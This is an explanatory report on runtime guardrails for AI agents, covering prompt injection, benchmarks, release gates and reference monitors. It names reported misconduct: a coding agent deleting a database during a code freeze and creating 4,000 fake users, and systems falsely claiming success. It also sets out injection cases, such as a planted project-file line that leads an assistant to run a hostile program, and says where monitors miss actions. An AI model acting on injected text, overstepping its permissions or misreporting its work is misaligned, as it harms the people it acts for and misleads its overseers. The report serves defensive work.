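# Runtime guardrails for AI agents: checks at tool and agent boundaries, and the limits of filtering prompt injection

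## Agents, tools and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. A runtime guardrail is a check, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that runs while the agent is in use. It can inspect, block or change what the agent reads and does, or refer the decision to a person. Agents now write code, answer email and move money, and in doing so they read a lot of text written by strangers. Some of that text can steer an agent into acting on the stranger's behalf. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and much of the work on runtime guardrails addresses it.

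Suppose a company runs an accounts agent that reads emails from suppliers, looks suppliers up in the company's register, and makes payments. It can also ask a separate research agent for help, such as finding a firm's registered address. The accounts agent receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. The email thanks the company for its last order, mentions that the supplier has changed banks, and gives the new account number, all in ordinary business language. It may be genuine, or it may come from a thief who will collect every payment from then on.

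### The agent loop

The model at the centre of this arrangement never touches the bank. It only produces text, and the ordinary software around it, the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the accounts agent would work the same way:

1. The harness assembles the input, or prompt. This holds the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request ("pay this week's invoices") and whatever has happened so far.
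2. Software turns the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens from them.
3. The new tokens, turned back into text, are either a final answer or a tool call: a structured request to run a named function, such as a payment, with stated arguments.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function and appends the result to the prompt.
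5. The model runs again on the longer prompt. The cycle ends when its output contains no tool call.

A single request can lead to many tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its kit for building agents, describes a complex task as taking dozens, and Bolin says there could be hundreds. The kit does not limit the number of rounds unless the developer sets a limit. Developers can also insert code between steps 3 and 4 to intercept, alter or block a call before it runs. If the code blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

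The prompt also grows during a run. On every call the model receives the full history, including all earlier tool calls and their results, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for the company's own coding agent. In Codex, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next. So an email that the accounts agent opened in its second round is still part of the input in its fortieth, when it fills in the payment form. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so in very long runs Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. The email may then be dropped while its claim about the new account remains in the list.

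A boundary is any point in the loop where data or a request passes from one component to another. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, identifies two boundaries as critical. The first is where the harness adds outside content, such as a web page, a document or an email, to the model's input. The second is where the harness runs a tool call from the model's output. At this second boundary, Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything executes. Attacks can also enter through stored memory and messages between agents. The accounts agent has all of these boundaries: the inbox, the register, the payment tool, its notes from earlier weeks, and the research agent. Guardrails can run at several of them.

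Two open protocols now standardise much of this traffic, though whatever comes back over either one still ends up as text in a prompt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the current version, the fifth, as a plain exchange of requests and responses. The company could offer its supplier register to the agent through an MCP server, a program that lists the available functions and answers calls to them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates its first stable version to 12 March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent using A2A publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents,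 even those built by another vendor, read the card and delegate tasks to it. The accounts agent could reach the research agent this way.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that its operator or user did not authorise. It is direct when it arrives in the user's own turn, as when a customer types a message into a shop's chatbot to override the shop's rules. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the system. Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has planted a line in the project's description file, which the user may never have seen, and that line leads the assistant to download and run a hostile program.

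The distinction depends on which sources are trusted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe the view they call standard in the research. The operator's instructions and the user's direct input are trusted, while retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, emails, stored memory and the output of other agents are untrusted. They add that trust in the user's input can be misplaced, because someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text. If a clerk copies the supplier's email into the chat and writes "please deal with this", text written by an outsider arrives as trusted user input.

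The effect of a prompt injection depends on which tools the agent can use. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), said at a June 2026 conference that a successful injection once produced a bad answer, but with an agent it can set off a chain of real actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Narisetty and colleagues conclude that injection in an agent with tools is more a problem of authorisation than of content.

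The bank-account email shows why that matters. It contains no command to a machine and nothing that looks like an attack, and an honest supplier who had changed banks would write the same words. Yet if the agent updates the register and pays the new account, the sender has obtained an action that nobody at the company approved, which meets the definition of injection. To tell whether the email is fraud, one would have to know who sent it and whether that sender's word is enough to change where the money goes, and the text alone can't establish either.

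### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modelled on SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many websites build an SQL query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make it part of the command and read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the query with placeholders, and the database's parser fixes its structure. The database then inserts the visitor's text and treats it only as values, whatever characters it contains.

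In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against carrying the comparison with SQL injection too far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model has no such internal division because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat the sentence as part of its instructions. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no comparable grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions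 wherever they appear.

Bolin describes how each item in a Codex prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The role labels reach the model in the same token sequence as everything else. Training makes the model tend to follow the ranking, but no parser enforces it. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which current models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one. In David C's view, such techniques overlay the two concepts on a technology that does not distinguish between them, though he grants that they can make attacks harder.

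He therefore compares prompt injection instead to the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore work on lowering the likelihood and the damage of an attack, and should consider leaving language models out of systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He writes only that prompt injection *may* never be fully mitigated, and his argument rests on how current models work. It shows that nobody can give the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives, but not that attacks must succeed often.

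Even if the model could perfectly separate instructions from data, a false account number in the supplier's email could still mislead the accounts agent. The number is data, and the agent needs that kind of data to do its job. Parameterised queries have the same limit. They stop a visitor from inserting a command through an address field, but they don't stop the visitor from entering a false address.

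### Scoring a defence

Researchers score a whole agent with two measures and a single filter or classifier with two more.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as sending money or deleting a file. A bad agent can also have a low rate, because an agent that fails at every task fails at the attacker's too. A second measure is therefore needed, task completion under attack, which is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still does what the user wanted. For a check that sorts items into harmless and harmful, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. A check that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless, because it also flags every harmless item.

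Suppose the accounts agent receives 2,000 supplier emails in a month, ten of them fraudulent, and a filter has a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%. The filter flags about 40 honest emails and eight fraudulent ones. Because five in six alarms are false, a clerk who reviews them will soon start approving them without checking. The company also loses two payments to the fraudulent emails that the filter missed.

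Summary scores can hide this. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector called Attention Tracker, which scored a perfect 1.00 on standard benchmarks in earlier research. The score was the area under the curve, which measures how well a detector ranks harmful items above harmless ones. On another set of attacks, the detector missed 69%.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The same paper cites success rates for attacks that adapted to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. For a company whose inbox is open to anyone, the rate for a hundred attempts is closer to the real exposure than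 the rate for one.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of the results on defences come from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and made-up emails, messages, bookings or bank records. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 27 injection tasks, each of which is an attacker's goal. Pairing every user task with every injection task within the same workplace gives 629 security cases.

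| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

In a security case, the agent works on the user's task, and the material it has to read includes the attacker's text. Two small programs then inspect the state of the simulated workplace to check whether the user's task is complete and whether the attacker's goal has been met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because text that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with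 no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A filter's false positives reduce benign utility, which fell sharply with one detector they tried because it stopped the agent so often on harmless content.

The scores in the original paper are out of date. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models also failed at the attacker's task. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a later version of the benchmark for a widely used testing framework, lists results that break this pattern. GPT-4o, from May 2024, completed 69% of tasks without attack and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, completed 89% and carried out the attacker's goal in 7%. The same page also shows why numbers from different papers are hard to compare. When its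 maintainers ran GPT-4o on their own version with the same named attack, the attack success rate was 31%. Their version uses different software to run the agent loop and has more injection tasks than the original, so the 17-point difference has more than one possible cause.

Researchers still use AgentDojo; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four of its workplaces. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to keep adding attacks to the benchmark, including adaptive ones, which an attacker revises in response to the defence. But Narisetty and colleagues complain that developers of defences have mostly reported their headline results against its fixed set of attacks.

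AgentDojo's banking cases are the closest to the accounts agent. In one of them, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants money sent to another account. Removing the payment tool would block the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying the bill. Across the whole benchmark, the tools that the user's task requires are enough to carry out the attack in 17% of cases. But the supplier's email differs from AgentDojo's standard attack, which is an overt instruction addressed to the model. A defence can do well on the benchmark by learning to spot or ignore such instructions. The email contains none, so a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that the agent would leave the old account number in place.

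## What a release test can and cannot certify

A release gate is an automated set of tests that a new version of a program must pass before it goes into use. It usually runs in a CI/CD (continuous integration and deployment) pipeline, which builds, tests and ships each change. For the accounts agent, a change could be a reworded instruction, a newer model or an extra tool. An ordinary gate runs each test once, which is enough only if the same input always gives the same output. Given the same input, an agent can pay an invoice correctly on one run and send the money to the wrong account on the next.

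### A gate for results that vary

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a gate that allows for this variation. The developer writes scenarios, each with an input and an evaluator, which is a rule or a second model that marks a run as acceptable or not. The developer also sets a threshold, the lowest acceptable pass rate. The agent attempts each scenario many times. Its observed pass rate is an estimate of the true one, so the gate calculates a confidence interval around it, normally at 95%. If the developer repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if it is entirely below, and "inconclusive" if the threshold falls inside it.

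Bhardwaj calculates the interval for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs, against a threshold of 85%. After 50 runs, the interval stretches from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, when the lower end is about 83%. Only with 200 runs does the lower end pass 85%. The observed success rate is 90% in all three cases, but 50 or 100 runs are too few for the developer to rely on it.

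A suite of scenarios fails if any scenario fails and passes only if they all pass. The gate also measures coverage, meaning how much of the agent's range the tests exercised. Bhardwaj scores it as five fractions, for tools, sequences of actions, internal states, extreme argument values and supported models. The overall score is their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product), so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. Verdict and coverage together settle the decision:

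| Verdict on the suite | Coverage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | At or above the minimum | Deploy |
| Pass | Below the minimum | Manual review |
| Inconclusive | Any | Manual review |
| Fail | Any | Block |

Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person because teams may prefer accepting some of them with human oversight to blocking them all. That is practical, but the reviewer may have no evidence beyond the test results. If reviewers approve most of the inconclusive versions, the gate mainly blocks those that testing has shown to be bad.

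A decision to deploy therefore certifies only that the agent very probably meets the threshold on these scenarios, with this model, prompt, set of tools and control logic. The coverage score adds less assurance than it seems to, since a single trivial call to the payment tool counts as covering that tool. Bhardwaj's gate can also run as a regression test, which fails a new version only if it is measurably worse than the previous one, so a version that is just as easy to hijack as its predecessor passes.

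### Why a pass may not be enough

The argument that gates are insufficient for agents has four premises:

1. An agent's behaviour varies between runs.
2. Its inputs, tools and connected agents change after release.
3. Some harms depend on long sequences of actions that no test covered.
4. Attackers choose their inputs after seeing the system.

If these premises are true, an agent can pass its release gate and still do serious harm. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, gives similar reasons why classical tests, though still necessary, are not sufficient. But most of the premises also hold, to some degree, for ordinary software, which companies release behind gates every day, so the argument works only if agents are worse in some way that matters.

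Variation between runs is the least serious problem for release gates. Ordinary programs have it too. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large projects came from "flaky" tests, which pass or fail without any change to the code. Engineers treat flakiness as a defect to remove, but in an agent it is normal behaviour. Repeated runs can measure it, though detecting rare failures takes many runs. An agent that an attacker can hijack in 3% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 test runs without being hijacked. To rule out a hijack rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 clean runs. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so testing one scenario that many times would cost $15,000 to $45,000. Gates for rare harms may therefore be unaffordable.

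Changes after release are harder to deal with. Bhardwaj imagines a support agent that sends 93% of customers' tickets to the right department on Monday. The provider then updates the model without notice, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. Engineers protect ordinary software from changes in outside services by fixing the versions they use. They can do this for parts of an agent, but not for the supplier emails it reads, and text in those emails can redirect what it does next. The agent's memory also changes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Singapore Consensus*, a report on AI safety research by more than 100 contributors, that an agent that retains information across sessions "may no longer behave as it did when it was approved for deployment".

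Mirto and colleagues count 14 papers on whether test results stay valid over time, compared with 105 mainly on agents' behaviour at a single point in time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality.

Agents can take too many different sequences of actions for a release test to cover them all. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that an agent can look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable result overall. The accounts agent might open an email, update the register and pay the account listed there, and each of these is part of its job. AgentDojo's banking workplace has eleven tools, which allow about 7 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty calls, even before counting different arguments. Ordinary programs also have more paths than anyone can test, so engineers test components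 separately and then check how they connect. Mirto and colleagues argue that this works less well for agents, whose failures often come from the way planning, memory, tools and other agents combine.

Bhardwaj's gate at least estimates how many sequences the tests have missed, with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a place:

estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

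Here *d* is the number of distinct sequences seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If tests produce 40 sequences, of which 20 appear once and five appear twice, the estimate is 40 + 400/10 = 80, and coverage is 50%. The estimate concerns sequences that more tests of the same kind would produce, so it gives no information about sequences that only an attacker's text would cause.

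Attackers are the most serious problem for a release test, because the pass rate is an average over inputs the developer chose, while an attacker can search for the inputs on which the agent does worst. Attackers probe ordinary software in the same way, but prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, so a defence that stops one wording may fail against another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on testing that accompanied the model, warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Attackers can also defeat text filters by revising their attacks until one gets through.

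### One attempt and a hundred

The success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, they come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Narisetty and colleagues describe the attacks as adaptive and the setting as coding. But according to Anthropic's system card, expert testers had refined the attacks against various leading models in an open competition, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. The card reports a separate coding test, in which adaptive attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model used extended thinking (a setting in which it reasons at length before acting).

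If attempts were independent, the success rate after *k* of them would be 1 − 0.953^*k*, which reaches 99% at a hundred. The measured rate is lower because some cases are harder to break. If each attempt succeeded 7.5% of the time on 63% of cases and never on the other 37%, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The rate would be 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as measured. On this reading, the figure for a single attempt is an average over cases that a patient attacker will nearly always break and cases that are safe.

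However, the data do not prove that any case is safe. They fit equally well if each attempt has a 7.8% chance of succeeding in 60% of cases and a 0.08% chance in the other 40%. The success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 33.7% after ten and 63.1% after a hundred. After a thousand attempts, it would still be 63% if the other 40% of cases were truly safe, but 82% if they were only very resistant. A developer who tested up to a hundred attempts could not tell which was true. A gate that tried each case once would reveal even less, because a model that resists 95.3% of single attempts passes a 95% threshold.

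By the summer of 2026 the published rates were much lower. The Opus 5 system card, in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives results on a newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
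| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between the two Claude models is a like-for-like improvement, but the fall from 63.0% isn't, because both the attacks and the number of attempts changed. According to the Japanese aggregator TechFeed, the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score. Even against Opus 5, an attacker is about ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts as with one.

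TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's own tests, in an update from August 2026. The article cautions that these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in actual use. They also cannot be compared with the figures for Opus 5, because each company tested with its own attacks.

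Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen show how much the choice of attacks matters. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack, even after 200 attempts, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger ones. Three months later, VentureBeat reported, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a similar setting succeeded in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The attacks may have been better, so the newer model was not necessarily weaker. The Opus 4.5 test also seems to have used only 14 scenarios, since every rate that the model's card gives for 200 attempts in this setting is a multiple of one fourteenth. If so, the perfect score was compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%.

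Safeguards also change the result. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. A company that deploys the model without the improved safeguards can't rely on the 1.4% figure. A company also can't treat a developer's test of a model as a test of the whole agent it has built around that model.

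### Incidents that a harness might have prevented

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 publicly reported safety incidents involving language models and agents, from March 2016 to January 2026. Their sources included research papers, security firms' reports, news coverage, and databases of incidents and software vulnerabilities. For each incident, they judged whether a harness with several layers of defence could have prevented it. The layers were input cleaning, permission checks on tools, output filters, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) and monitoring of the whole run.

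They judged 40 incidents fully preventable and 11 partly so. They attributed only one mainly to the system's internal goals, and it involved CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. In another case they discuss, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was meant to change anything, and then created 4,000 fake users. A rule requiring a person's approval for deletions could have prevented the deletion, however the model had done in earlier tests.

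We can't infer from these numbers that runtime checks would stop three-quarters of future incidents, because Ng and colleagues judged each case in hindsight, from public accounts, already knowing which action to block. A check that would have stopped an incident might also have blocked a good deal of legitimate work. They present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of cause in every case, and they mark one case as disputed. Some of the systems were also very different from today's agents; the earliest was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016.

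The survey also does not cover whether a better release test would have caught the same faults. Developers set up several of the defences credited in the survey, such as sandboxes and tool permissions, before release. The survey is therefore good evidence that controls outside the model matter, but weaker evidence that those controls have to make their decisions while the agent runs.

Ng and colleagues also want the harness to check that good actions really happened. In a second audit, they examined 32 cases (one of them disputed) in which a system claimed success but had produced something false, broken, incomplete or harmful. For each case, they proposed the minimum evidence needed, such as the result of looking up a legal citation or rerunning a program's tests. If the accounts agent claimed to have paid an invoice, the harness would accept the claim only after finding the payment in the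 bank's records. This would catch a false report of payment, but it would not bring back money sent to a thief. Preventing that loss requires a check before the payment, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge for destructive actions in general.

A review of public documentation for 12 public systems and test harnesses found that 11 recorded tool output. Only two had a documented rule requiring evidence before acceptance, and one of those was a benchmark. The review could have missed controls that companies had not described.

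### What gates still do well

Gates remain a cheap way to find out whether a change has made an agent worse. Bhardwaj estimates that a developer needs about 100 runs of each scenario to detect a ten-point fall in the pass rate. A sequential test can reduce that number by comparing, after every run, how well the results fit "no worse than the threshold" and "worse by at least ten points", and stopping once the evidence for either is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it stopped after 22 runs on average, which cut the cost of a check from about 29 cents to 6 cents.

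Those experiments were easy, though. Every agent passed every test, so the experiments measured how much testing it took to confirm that nothing was wrong, not the chance of catching a fault. Most of the models produced fewer than 150 tokens per run, far fewer than an agent that makes dozens of tool calls would produce. Bhardwaj also left out deliberate attacks and runs of hundreds of steps. The statistical theory behind the method is old and sound, but the method has yet to be shown to catch real regressions in long-running agents.

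Periodic retesting partly addresses the problem of changes after a release test. Bengio and colleagues make "validated deployment" one of ten principles for managing agents. It calls for developers and deployers to set release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work, and to keep reassessing the agent in use instead of approving it once. Bengio and colleagues also describe an Amazon Web Services scheme in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security event, and suggest that independent evaluators test agents in realistic, changing environments.

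Retesting shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed but does not eliminate it. If the accounts agent receives 2,000 supplier emails a month and is retested every week, it handles about 460 emails between tests. A silent model update the day after a test could affect how it handles most of them, and an attacker needs only one malicious email to succeed. Monitoring the agent's actual runs can reveal some faults between tests.

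Finally, some faults belong to the design, and a runtime check is a poor place to repair them. Koch argues that a filter alone cannot usually make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools that it does not need. He proposes a way of deciding where a control should go. It suits runtime if the harness can see the relevant facts before the action, if the rule is precise and needs little human judgment, and if a later review would come too late. He works through a purchasing agent as an example:

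- "Only approved suppliers may receive purchase orders" suits a runtime check, since the harness can compare the supplier with a list before the order goes out.
- "Purchases above €5,000 need human approval" does too, because the amount is known in advance.
- "The agent may use only the systems it needs" is also a good candidate, though Koch rates it slightly lower. He pairs narrow login rights, set at the design stage, with runtime authorisation of particular tools and actions.
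- "Supplier rankings should be fair" needs careful design, audits and human review, because no simple rule can settle it at the moment of action.

Koch offers this as a method for design reviews and has not tested it on working agents. The reasoning is still persuasive, because limiting access also simplifies the remaining runtime checks. If the accounts agent's login also opened the payroll system, a runtime check would have to recognise every way an attacker might misuse payroll, while removing that access would prevent all such misuse. A release gate can also verify an access limit more firmly than it can verify behaviour. The list of systems a login opens does not vary from run to run, so the gate can check it once and needs no confidence interval.

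## Where a runtime check can sit

Koch's rule that only approved suppliers may receive purchase orders suits a runtime check because the harness can compare the supplier with a list before the order goes out. This works only if every order passes through the check. An agent can often reach the same result by several routes, and a check on one route doesn't cover the others.

### The reference monitor

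The standard that engineers still apply to runtime checks is more than fifty years old. It comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but these computers also needed protection from malicious users who were authorised to log in and could write and run programs. An agent that has read a hostile email poses a similar danger, because it has a legitimate login and may be acting for the attacker.

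Anderson's solution was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. He set three requirements:

1. The monitor must always run. If some programs can skip it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards. Engineers call this requirement complete mediation.
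2. It must be tamperproof, because a program that can alter the monitor can defeat it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Commercial systems of the day did not meet the requirements for a monitor. The hardware of the HIS 635 mainframe confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program needed the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

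Anderson thought a narrower system was feasible on existing machines if its builders were trustworthy. Its users could only send queries to a database, and the monitor would check each query. An accounts agent with three fixed tools resembles such a user. If the company also gives the agent a command line where it can write and run programs, it resembles the general programmer Anderson was worried about.

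Designers of agent controls still claim his three properties for their systems. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a proxy that relays all MCP traffic between an agent and its tools. The proxy runs in a separate process from the model, and engineers can test each of its four layers of rules in isolation. Its claim to complete mediation depends on the agent having no other path to the tools. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) objects to this kind of reasoning in general, arguing that if a control covers only the tools an agent has declared, complete mediation is an assumption about the deployment and not a property of the control. Such a control does not cover a script that the agent writes and runs.

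Keeping a runtime check small also has limits as a safeguard. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy engine whose core functions have mathematical proofs. Its users still have to trust the compiler and the surrounding software, and the engine can't enforce a rule that the operator forgot to write.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor knows the steps so far but not the ones to come. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which every violation happens at some definite step, after which nothing can make the run acceptable again. Written out for a rule *P* and any run σ, finite or infinite:

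if *P*(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that *P*(τ) is false for every run τ that begins with σ′

"Never pay an unlisted account" is a safety property because each violation is a particular payment, and the monitor can halt the agent just before it. "Every invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property. The agent could still pay an invoice tomorrow however long it has waited, so there is no step at which the rule has definitely been broken. Halting the agent would only guarantee that the invoice stays unpaid. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce, in which a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but can't make the seller deliver.

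Adding a deadline doesn't let a halting monitor enforce the rule. "Every invoice is paid within 30 days" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment, but stopping the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing with an invoice unpaid.

A rule can depend on everything the agent has done so far. Basin and colleagues (2012) count history-based access rules among those that can be enforced. Schneider gives the example of a machine with two states. In the first, the program may send messages. Reading a file moves the machine to the second, where any attempt to send a message halts the program. A rule of this form could stop the accounts agent from emailing anyone after it has opened the payroll.

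Secrecy is harder to enforce at runtime because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent has read a file, which also blocks some harmless messages.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can suppress a program's steps and insert new ones, as well as halt the program. Such a monitor can hold back a series of steps while pretending to carry them out, then release them together once the series is acceptable. It could enforce "no payment without a ledger entry" even if the agent issues the payment before writing the entry. A monitor that can only halt would have to stop the agent at the payment, because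 the entry would still be missing.

These monitors still cannot enforce the invoice rule, though. Ligatti and colleagues show that they cannot in general enforce "whatever the program opens, it must eventually close" when several things can be open at once. In a busy accounts office, a new invoice may always arrive before the agent has paid the last one. Each invoice eventually gets paid, but at least one is always outstanding, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it is holding back. The monitor could pay every invoice itself on arrival, but that would alter runs that already obeyed the rule, which their definition of enforcement excludes. It might also lack the secret keys that a payment needs.

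A monitor also can't hold back an action if the agent needs its real result to continue. For example, it can't pretend to send an email, see what the agent does with the reply, and then decide whether to send the email, because there is no reply until the email is sent.

Hempel and colleagues apply these ideas to an agent running inside a virtual machine. A monitor releases, refuses or defers each file change and network request that would leave the machine. A deferred file change goes into a copy that only the agent can see, while a deferred request waits and the agent continues with a stand-in reply. In their example, an online guide leads a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent commits code. The monitor defers the installation because it could be ordinary set-up. When the program later tries to send out a private key, the monitor refuses the request. A second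 decision-maker, by default a language model, then discards the program based on that evidence.

On AgentDojo, this monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. With no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent. A version that refused everything its policy did not explicitly allow was about equally secure, but its agent completed only 42.7% of tasks.

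Deferring a decision helps only if evidence of a problem appears before the monitor has to decide. In the supplier email example, it probably would not. The payment to the new account looks normal throughout the run, and the first sign of trouble may be a complaint from the real supplier weeks later.

### Four positions for a monitor

Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A monitor can enforce a rule against sending messages only if it recognises all of these ways, which depends largely on where the monitor sits.

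A gateway is a service on the network between the harness and the tool servers. It receives the full content of each request that passes through it, so it can, for example, check the account number in a payment against a list. But a harness can also start a tool server as a program on its own machine and exchange messages with it directly. The gateway does not receive those messages.

The harness's own permission step comes between the model's tool call and its execution. It has the tool's name, the arguments and the session context, and it applies however the harness reaches the tool. However, it checks only the request, which may reveal little about what will follow. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must run its tests before committing code. If the agent has put the commit inside a script, the permission step receives only a request to run the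 script.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the full text of a command may not be enough to tell whether it is safe. In its example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the first is harmless. Running a command to find out what it does is also unsafe if the test run can leak the data.

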